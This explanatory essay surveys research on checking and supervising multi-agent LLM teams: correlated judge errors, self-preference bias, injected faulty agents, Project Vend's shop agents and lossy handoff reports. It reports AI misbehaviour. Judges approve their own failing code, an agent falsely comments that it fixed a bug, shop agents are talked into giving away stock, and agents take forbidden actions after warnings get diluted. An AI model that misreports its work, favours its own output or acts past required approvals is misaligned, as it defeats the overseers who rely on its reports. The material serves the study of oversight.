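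A weak checker can also reject work that is better than its own. Kim, Garg and colleagues used each judge model's own answers as the answer key, and each judge underrated models that were more accurate than itself. This is a problem for teams that save money by having a cheap model check a stronger one with no other evidence.

Using a checker from another company seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why it may not achieve much. If two checkers accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

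$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Choosing checkers from different model families lowers ρ, but the share of false claims that both accept also depends on how often each is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by training simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so testing a pair on known errors is a better guide than which companies made the models.

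Adding more judges runs into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts that into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

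The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had made independent errors. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this test and better on two others, but nobody could have identified that judge without the answers. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and people often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

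A second checker still has some value at a correlation of 0.39. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, both will miss about 10% of them, instead of the 4% expected from independent checkers. In the example of 1,000 outputs, about 1.2% of the accepted outputs would then be wrong, roughly half the 2.3% with a single checker.

Using a judge that isn't an ordinary language model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of judge, called decision models, and found that their errors were correlated. The vendor of one decision model warns that it may read negation too literally, but language models explicitly told to watch for negation still repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors. Disagreement among the human raters may explain some of the overlap.

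### Models that check their own work

A checker is most closely related to the worker when both are the same model. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models to read computer programs and predict whether they would pass particular tests, then compared the predictions with the actual test results. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say that it passed if the program was its own rather than an unrelated model's. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 1.8, and two of the 12 models showed no preference for their own programs.

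The ratio could have a cause other than GPT-5 favouring its own style. If GPT-5 misinterpreted a problem when writing a program, it will probably make the same mistake when checking it, whereas an unrelated model's failure may be a simple slip that any strong checker would notice. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains when they control for difficulty, but the 20-fold figure compares different sets of failed tests.

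Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions on which a judge's own answer was the worse of two and measured how often the judge still preferred it. Then they replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model. If the judge preferred the replacement just as often, authorship could not be the reason.

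On one set of general requests, a small Qwen2.5 model gave its own worse answers an average 37.6% chance of being better. Subtracting its preference for the replacement answers left only 4.9 percentage points. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, about half of the reported self-preference results lost statistical significance. But on the same general requests, a larger Qwen2.5 model still preferred its own answers by 11.9 points after the same subtraction.

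Those models are old, but a newer study also found self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. The models included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and recent versions of Gemini and Qwen. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was nearly three places for GPT-5.6 Sol and a third of a place for the smaller Qwen model.

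Showing the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, so the judges apparently weren't favouring answers because of the author's name. Removing the list of marking criteria made little difference. A model may find its own medical reasoning convincing even where it is wrong. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their physician review, so the results show that judges disagree about their own answers but don't show which judge is right.

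Another checker has to find the mistakes a model approves in its own work, whether the model is biased toward its own output or still fails to detect them. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five model families reduced the bias without removing it. Including good judges mattered more than including different families, which fits what Gorbett and colleagues found.

### Teams with a deliberately faulty agent

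Experiments on single answers can't show how far an error spreads through a team. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct test than the error amplification figures, by putting one faulty agent into each of six existing teams. In some runs, the researchers rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes. In others, they intercepted its messages and inserted errors, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences. The other agents were not told about the fault. The teams wrote short programs, solved trick arithmetic problems, translated sentences and judged which of two texts was better.

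| Structure | How agents communicate | Average drop in score |
| :- | :- | -: |
| Hierarchical | One agent above others that also talk to each other | 5.5 points |
| Flat | Agents talk to each other as equals | 10.5 points |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 points |

The ranking favours a supervisor, but Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' smaller drop to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of an answer. In one of these teams, two agents debated the same question and a judge chose the answer. The product launch has only one version each of the schedule, contract and price, so a supervisor there couldn't replace a faulty one with a sound alternative.

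The averages are also less reliable than they look. Each structure has only two teams, and one linear team and one flat team did only the programming task, so the results for the other three tasks compare two hierarchical teams with one linear team and one flat team. The paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical teams, depending on how the errors were introduced, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 5.5. All the teams ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Current models are much better at spotting mistakes, and would probably also be better at hiding them if instructed to.

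A fault nearer the top of a team may do more damage. In the team that imitates a software company, a faulty product manager reduced the programming score to 22.0, and a faulty programmer reduced it to 26.8. In a two-agent team, the score was 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent following them was faulty. Each gap is only seven or eight problems out of 164, so both could be chance, but the direction makes sense because an agent whose job is to follow instructions is poorly placed to notice that they are wrong.

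Huang and colleagues also added two kinds of checking. An "inspector" was an extra agent that read and corrected every message. A "challenger" was no extra agent at all, only an instruction that let the existing agents question what they received. This table gives the programming scores of one linear team:

| Checking | No fault | Faulty instructions | Errors inserted in messages |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
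| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

The paper's claim that checking recovered up to 96.4% of the loss comes from using both methods together against faulty instructions. Letting agents object recovered nearly as much as a dedicated inspector against faulty instructions, and more against inserted errors. So the team needed someone to question the work, but the existing agents could do it.

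### A shopkeeper and its manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tried supervision in a small, real business. An agent called Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, ordering stock and setting prices. In the first phase, it worked alone, lost money and let employees talk it into selling at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner, Andon Labs, switched it to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), improved its tools and gave it a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. The manager set targets and required Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision.

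After the manager was added, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up all the revenue from a sale. The manager refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money despite the manager.

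The two agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many weaknesses. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, the shopkeeper and the manager were both ready to go ahead until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The manager also didn't keep the shopkeeper on task. The two sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic changed their instructions.

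Procedures helped more. The shopkeeper now had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Both went up but became more realistic. The inventory system also showed what each item had cost, which made it harder to sell at a loss by accident. Adding a separate agent to design and sell custom clothing worked better than adding the manager. Anthropic thinks this was partly because the two sellers had clearly different jobs.

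The improvement in Project Vend's profits can't be credited to any single change, because the models, tools and instructions all changed and employees grew tired of pushing for bargains. The manager's approvals are better evidence, because they show what it let through, regardless of profits.

The shop did worse with customers who were still trying to trick it. Wall Street Journal reporters tested the same pair of agents, and within days the shopkeeper had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, according to To Vima. The reporters also staged a "boardroom coup" against the manager. If a checker accepts a customer's word about who is in charge, customers can get around all its other rules.

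Andon Labs has kept the basic design. Fortune (2026) describes its later businesses, including a café, in which a lead agent directs other agents that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. People still do the physical work.

### Outside evidence and reading alone

The shop's procedures worked by making the agent look something up. The manager mostly read the shopkeeper's requests and decided whether they seemed reasonable. Other checks differ in the same way:

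| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Reading alone | Gaps, contradictions in the text, claims the checker knows are false | Mistakes the checker would make itself |
| Running tests | Crashes and wrong results in the cases tested | Cases nobody tested, and requirements the test's author misunderstood |
| Comparing with source documents | Invented or misquoted facts | Errors in the sources, and sources nobody looked for |
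| Using a proof checker | Invalid steps in a formal proof | A valid proof of the wrong statement |

Pombal and colleagues tested how well 12 models could tell, by reading a text, whether it had followed its instructions. One set of instructions included simple rules such as "no commas", which a short program can check perfectly, but the models were right only 81% to 91% of the time. Even high accuracy can be misleading. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a checker that approves every output is right 90% of the time without catching any errors.

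Text can also mislead a reader about the code beside it. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an agent noticed a bug in a program, and the programmer returned the same faulty line with a comment saying that it had fixed the bug. The agent then approved the code. The comment misled all six teams, but it would not have affected the result of a test. One team ran its code through an external program before accepting it, and syntax errors inserted into that code, which break the rules of the programming language, had little effect on the team's score. Errors in what the code did harmed most teams more, because code with these errors can run normally and still give the wrong answer.

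Outside evidence helps only with the property it measures. ChatDev's reviewers often checked little more than whether code compiled, but a chess program can compile and still break the rules of chess. A test is also a weak check if the same agent wrote both the test and the code. An agent that mistakenly applies a discount before tax will probably write a test with the same mistake. Someone else has to write the test from the original request or take the expected result from a trusted source.

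Proof checkers provide the strictest kind of outside evidence. These programs accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and rules. But a person or an agent must first translate the question into formal language. If the translation leaves out a condition, the program can correctly approve a proof that doesn't answer the original question.

When no test or document exists, a supervisor can still look for signs that the checker is unreliable. Gorbett and colleagues ask a checker separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one, and the supervisor can detect this without knowing arithmetic. If two checkers each accept both claims, they share an error.

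This method can't detect a mistake that the checker makes consistently. If a checker wrongly accepts "larger" and also rejects "smaller", its answers don't contradict each other. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models accepted in their written answers, depending on the dataset, and the rest looked like ordinary agreement.

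In Isotopes AI's records of the Team of Rivals, the code and chart critics, which worked with the results of running the code, dealt with 87.8% of the sessions that had no clean first pass. The final critic, which judged the overall output, dealt with only 14.6% of the rest. The easier errors had already gone by then, so the figures don't mean that the final critic was six times worse. A team therefore can't estimate the benefit of another check by assuming it will catch the same share of errors as the last one.

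Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe three kinds of results that users still rejected. In some, the system had misunderstood the request but correctly carried out what it thought the user meant. Some didn't suit the user's taste. Others applied a sound method to an unusual case, such as a company whose financial year ends at a different time. A stronger critic might catch the last kind. For the first two, the system didn't know what the user wanted and could only find out by asking.

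## What a supervisor misses when it works from reports

Even a supervisor that never misjudges what it reads could approve the faulty product launch. Suppose each of the four agents sends it a short report instead of the full document. The scheduling agent reports that it simplified the plan to save time and that the product will be ready in the first quarter. The contract agent reports that the contract promises first-quarter delivery. The pricing agent gives a price and describes it as suitable for the agreed product. These reports don't conflict. The two delivery dates and the missing feature are in the full documents, which the supervisor never opened.

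Supervisors normally work from reports. According to Anthropic, a worker in Claude Code can explore dozens of files, but only its final message goes back to the agent that started it. So the worker decides which facts matter, usually without knowing what the other workers have found.

A mistake can even make the reports more consistent with one another. Reid and colleagues describe an imaginary manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent books overtime, and the logistics agent hires trucks and warehouses. A supervisor that compared their reports would find no contradiction.

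### Two reports of the same length

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, work out how much a coordinator can do with short reports. Their example is a service centre with twelve appointments and the capacity for eleven. An outside provider may be able to take some of the appointments, and one such provider is enough to serve all twelve. For each appointment, a specialist agent reads the record of outside providers and sends the coordinator a yes or a no. It could answer either of two questions:

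| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Is provider P free? | The coordinator can assign P and finish | Another provider may be free, so the coordinator may still have to open the record |
| Is any provider free? | A plan exists, but the coordinator has to open the record to find the name | The coordinator can ignore this record |

Both answers are equally short and can be perfectly accurate, but they leave the coordinator with different work.

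The difference can be large. Suppose a centre has 100 appointments and capacity for 99. Each appointment has a 90% chance of having no outside provider, and 100 possible providers share the other 10% equally. If every specialist reports whether one named provider is free, the coordinator can finish immediately about 10% of the time, which is the best that yes-or-no reports can achieve. But with these reports it opens about nine records on average, by Ao and colleagues' formula, and all 100 in the worst case. If the specialists instead report whether any provider is free, the coordinator almost never finishes immediately but never opens more than one record. A company that judged its reports by how often the supervisor could decide without further reading would choose the ones that require more reading on average.

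### What a second reading can fix

Ao and colleagues split the risk of a wrong decision into two parts. Let *H* stand for everything the coordinator has in front of it, including the request, the reports and any records it has opened. Then

$$\text{risk} = V(H) + e(H), \qquad V(H) = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \max_a P(a \text{ is correct} \mid H)\right]$$

where *a* is a possible decision and 𝔼 means the average over the situations that could arise. *V*(*H*) is the lowest risk that anyone could achieve with this information. *e*(*H*) is the extra risk that comes from using the information badly.

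Suppose that, given the reports, the best plan is 60% likely to be correct, but the coordinator picks one that is only 45% likely to be correct. The coordinator's risk of error is then 55%. Of this, 40 percentage points are *V*(*H*), the risk that remains even with the best plan, and 15 are *e*(*H*), the risk added by picking a worse one. A reviewer that reads only the same reports can remove at most those 15 points. To get the risk below 40%, someone has to go back to the sources, because thinking about a report can't restore what the worker left out, as the data processing inequality also implies.

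Ao and colleagues tested this with language agents on eight small service-centre problems. A planner proposed an assignment from the reports alone. Two new agents then reviewed the proposal, but only one could open the records.

| Procedure | Correct decisions | Extra records read, on average |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Planner alone | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| Reviewer with the same reports | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| Reviewer that could open records | 8 of 8 | 2.25 |

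The planner and the first reviewer had already made the best possible decision from the reports in every case, so *e*(*H*) was zero and the first reviewer had nothing to correct. Eight small cases can't show how common this is. Agents often misuse the information they have, and a second look at the same reports could help when they do. For example, a coordinator received the legal team's conditions for a discount and never passed them on.

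The split is also hard to measure outside an experiment. Calculating *V*(*H*) requires the probability of every possible situation, which the researchers knew because they generated the cases. Their model assumes that reports are accurate and that records don't change while the agents work. In the product launch, the scheduling agent dropped a feature after work had started, so an accurate early report would have become wrong.

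### Reports that complement each other

The value of a report also depends on what the other workers report. Suppose two providers must attend the same appointment, and each has one free slot in a five-day week with five slots a day. A different specialist checks each calendar and may report either the day or the time of the free slot.

If both specialists report the day and both answer "Tuesday", five slots remain possible. The coordinator can ask one provider about one slot at a time, and it may need five checks to be certain. If one specialist reports "Tuesday" and the other "ten o'clock", only one slot is possible, and two checks are always enough. Ao and colleagues call the first design identical reports and the second crossed reports. Each specialist reveals the same amount about its own provider in both designs, so testing each report individually would not show the difference.

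With identical reports, though, the coordinator knows immediately that no shared slot exists if the two days differ. When the two calendars are independent, the days differ 80% of the time, and identical reports need less than one check on average, compared with 1.2 for crossed reports. Crossed reports are better when a match is likely or when the worst case matters most.

Giving every worker the same report template can therefore be a mistake. Ao and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of allocation problems, each specialist needs only one of two kinds of report. One names the most likely providers, and the other shows whether any provider exists. The best design often mixes the two, even among specialists with identical jobs. In a calculation with 128 appointments and a shortage of 32, the coordinator had to open an average of 24.1 records under the best mix, compared with 32.0 if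 every specialist reported availability and 34.6 if every specialist named likely providers.

The savings were smaller with language agents. On 24 problems with four to eight appointments, the coordinator opened 1.0 record on average with mixed reports, 1.46 with names and 1.58 with availability. Including the records the specialists had already read, the totals were 7.0, 7.5 and 7.6. The coordinator made the right decision every time with all three designs, so better reports saved reading but prevented no errors. Choosing the mix also requires a good estimate of how often providers are free, which a new team won't have.

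### Facts that never arrive and facts that go unused

In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) look for where a team loses the information it needs. The message format may not be able to carry the information, the sender may leave out the relevant fact, or the recipient may have everything and still get the answer wrong. Chu and Shen mainly tested two open models, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, on artificial tasks with known correct answers.

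In the simplest task, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one the company delivered. If each reports the probability that the connectors match, both correctly answer 50%, and the recipient learns nothing. If each reports the connector type, the recipient can tell whether they match. In a longer version that also involved capacity and temperature, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the facts gave it in all 60. Both models had calculated their probabilities exactly, so more capable workers would not have helped.

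A supervisor that asks its workers only how confident they are can run into the same problem. Probabilities are enough when each agent has independent evidence about the same question. In another task, three agents each read a sensor that was right 70% of the time, and a formula that combined their probabilities without counting shared evidence twice recovered the exact answer. Reporting only confidence suits redundant work better than complementary work, where the answer often depends on how two facts relate.

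The third task tested whether agents choose the right facts. One agent had an error code and another had a manual with 16 or 64 entries, and their messages could total only 64 tokens. This table gives the results for the larger Qwen model:

| How the manual's holder chose what to send | Correct answers out of 100 |
| :- | -: |
| The model chose entries without knowing the code | 69 |
| A program sent as many entries as would fit | 74 |
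| The model learned the code first | 100 |

The model did worse than the program partly because its instructions suggested a limit of five entries, when seven would have fitted. Asking first solved the problem but took three model calls instead of one, and about 12,200 tokens instead of 4,700. Using a program to compress the whole manual into a short code also solved it. The model then answered correctly in all 50 cases tested, without anyone asking first.

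Compression eventually made the text hard to use. A manual with 1,024 entries fit in a 256-token message, but the larger model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. With eight times as much room for reasoning, it answered all 25. In Ao and colleagues' terms, the missing manual entries raised *V*(*H*). Misreading the code was a case of *e*(*H*), which more reasoning could remove.

An agent also has to remember to ask. A small Gemma model left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges. The final reader answered correctly in all 16 cases where it received both the code and the right entry.

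These are small models and artificial tasks, and stronger models handle divided information better, as Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 showed. But groups with divided information can still do much worse in less artificial discussions. Chu and Shen cite HiddenBench, a test in which such groups were right 30.1% of the time across 15 models, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the information.

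### When the orchestrator is the weak point

An orchestrator can also fail when it receives good reports. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined failures in four centralised teams, built for research reports, programming, web browsing and document retrieval. The teams were tested on seven benchmarks, including GAIA, BrowseComp and HumanEval, with GPT-4o as the orchestrator and GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the workers. Human annotators assigned each failure either to the orchestrator, for mistakes in planning or choosing a worker, or to a worker, for mistakes in using its tools.

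On average, the orchestrator was responsible for 67.7% of the failures and the workers for the rest. The orchestrator's share was highest (79.0%) in the retrieval team, where it often failed to combine conflicting reports.

Annotators had only two categories to choose from, which probably makes the orchestrator look worse than it was. If a worker leaves out a fact and the orchestrator then plans badly, the annotator sees a planning mistake. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that coping with workers' errors adds to the orchestrator's load, which partly explains its share. Another of their tests supports this. They fitted a curve to the rise and fall in orchestrators' uncertainty about which worker to use next. When they replaced the workers' outputs with correct evidence, the size of the swings fell from 3.16 to 0.49.

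More reasoning did not make these orchestrators better. With its reasoning effort turned down, GPT-5 got 30.2% of steps right instead of 25.1%, and used about 69% fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model's own reasoning can crowd out the instructions and reports it should be following. Extra reasoning did help in Chu and Shen's manual task, but there the model only had to decode one short message and had no team to manage. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are now old, so the exact percentages may not hold for current orchestrators.

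*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build scientific and business tools, breaks the causes down further. When a finished tool looks for its input under the wrong name, the orchestrator may never have learned the right name, it may have known the name but not passed it on, or the worker may have ignored it. In one run on Claude Opus 4.8, the orchestrator's instructions named the field that would contain uploaded files, but the orchestrator left the name out when it delegated the programming. The worker guessed several other names, so the finished contract-review tool never received the contract. Supervisors therefore lose information when they delegate work as well as when they receive reports.

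Failures like this are easy to overlook. *OrchestraBench* (2026), another benchmark, points out that a task sent to the wrong worker can still produce a plausible answer, and that a final score doesn't show which of the orchestrator's decisions went wrong. This may be one reason why counts based on users' complaints look different, since users can only report the failures they notice. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) places 22.0% of the problems it collected under orchestration and execution, a category that includes failed handoffs and jobs that don't stop.

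Reid and colleagues describe how an orchestrator's limitations can become bottlenecks for the whole system. Extra workers can cover for each other, but usually no other agent covers for the orchestrator. If it misunderstands one job in ten and no one corrects the plan, even perfect workers can't raise the team's success rate above 90%. Reid and colleagues recommend listing the functions that only one agent can perform and testing those most thoroughly.

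In debating teams, access to evidence seems to matter more than hierarchy. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks on open models and compared designs that differed in a single feature. Adding a hierarchy made the group's answer switch back and forth less, but it did not significantly reduce failures. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on multi-hop questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Without retrieval, these agents had little information beyond their own memory, so a supervisor that already has good reports would probably gain less from opening the sources.

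### Fields that keep a warning in force

One remedy is to require certain facts in every report. A free-form summary can mention a fact and still weaken it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A reviewing agent finds that a document needs security approval before it can leave the company, and that the approval is missing. The note to the next agent describes the approval as a formality that can wait. That agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and sends the document anyway.

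In one experiment by Sun and colleagues, 97.2% of the notes no longer showed that a problem was a reason to stop work after several rounds of summarising, and 31.9% of the runs ended in a forbidden action. In another, they repaired damaged notes by adding four fields: whether the work must stop, what is missing, who can provide it, and what to do in the meantime.

| Note that the next agent received | Recognised that it had to stop | Took the forbidden action |
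| :- | -: | -: |
| Damaged note | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields added | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| All except the instruction to stop | 40.6% | 7.0% |

The researchers filled in the fields from the correct record, which real workers may fail to do. A worker can't enter a problem it hasn't recognised, and the form's designer has to anticipate which facts will matter. The agent that acted on the notes was also told to treat them as authoritative. When the researchers told it to check for authorisation instead, forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, even though the notes were still damaged. That instruction protects against one known danger, but the next agent in the chain would still receive the same bad note.

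### Links to the record and the right to object

If each claim links to its source, the supervisor can check a figure without repeating the whole search. In Reid and colleagues' factory example, a suitable test is to time how long a manager takes to trace the excessive orders back to the misread chart.

Links to the original records matter more in a team with several layers. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied chains of agents that pass on what they have learned, and found that most of the information loss came from summarising earlier summaries. That loss disappeared when each agent wrote its summary from the original record, but this requires the team to keep the records and each layer to read more.

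Workers can also report problems before they finish a job. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li et al., 2026) describes a system in which a worker can pause at any step and send the orchestrator its status, a request and the evidence for it. The orchestrator can then change the worker's goal, tools, context or budget, or stop it. Without these messages, the orchestrator has to wait for the final report. If a problem arises at a random point in a 50-step job and the team has ten steps to react, the final report arrives soon enough in only 20% of cases.

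On three benchmarks covering research, digital assistance and software, this design improved task success by an average of 9.1% over the strongest alternative. The design can't help with a problem the worker doesn't notice. Each pause also takes the orchestrator's attention, and the orchestrator can reject a correct objection, as the lead did in the simulated security incident.

### How much of the record to read

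The remaining option is for the supervisor to open some of the records itself, which uses more of its context window than reading summaries. In *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, compressing a worker's 28,000-token result into a 1,500-token summary lets an orchestrator keep track of about 19 times as many results. The table applies these figures to a supervisor with a 200,000-token context window, ignoring the space it needs for its own work.

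| What the supervisor reads | Tokens per worker, on average | Workers that fit |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Reports only | 1,500 | 133 |
| Reports and one record in ten | 4,300 | 46 |
| Reports and half the records | 15,500 | 12 |
| Reports and every record | 29,500 | 6 |

Reading one record in ten at random will soon expose a habit that all the workers share, such as leaving out delivery dates. But it has only a 10% chance of finding a fact that a single worker omitted. Choosing records that could change the decision usually works better. Under Ao and colleagues' rule, a coordinator can safely stop reading once one plan would be correct in every situation consistent with what it knows. In the product launch, "first quarter" could mean a schedule that meets the contract or one that breaks it, so the supervisor should look up the two exact dates.

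The order in which a supervisor opens records also matters. In one of Ao and colleagues' examples, either of two providers would complete the plan. The first is certain to be available, but opening its record takes 10 units of effort. The second has a 90% chance of being available, and opening its record takes 1 unit. Starting with the second record takes 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 units on average, compared with 10 for starting with the first.

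A supervisor that reads every record has the same information as a single agent with the whole context, plus the reports. It may still benefit from workers that searched in parallel, and it can judge their work without having done it. But like the single agent, it has to use a long context well, and the team does much of the reading twice. The four launch documents might come to 20 pages, which a supervisor could easily read, but a single agent could also have written them all.
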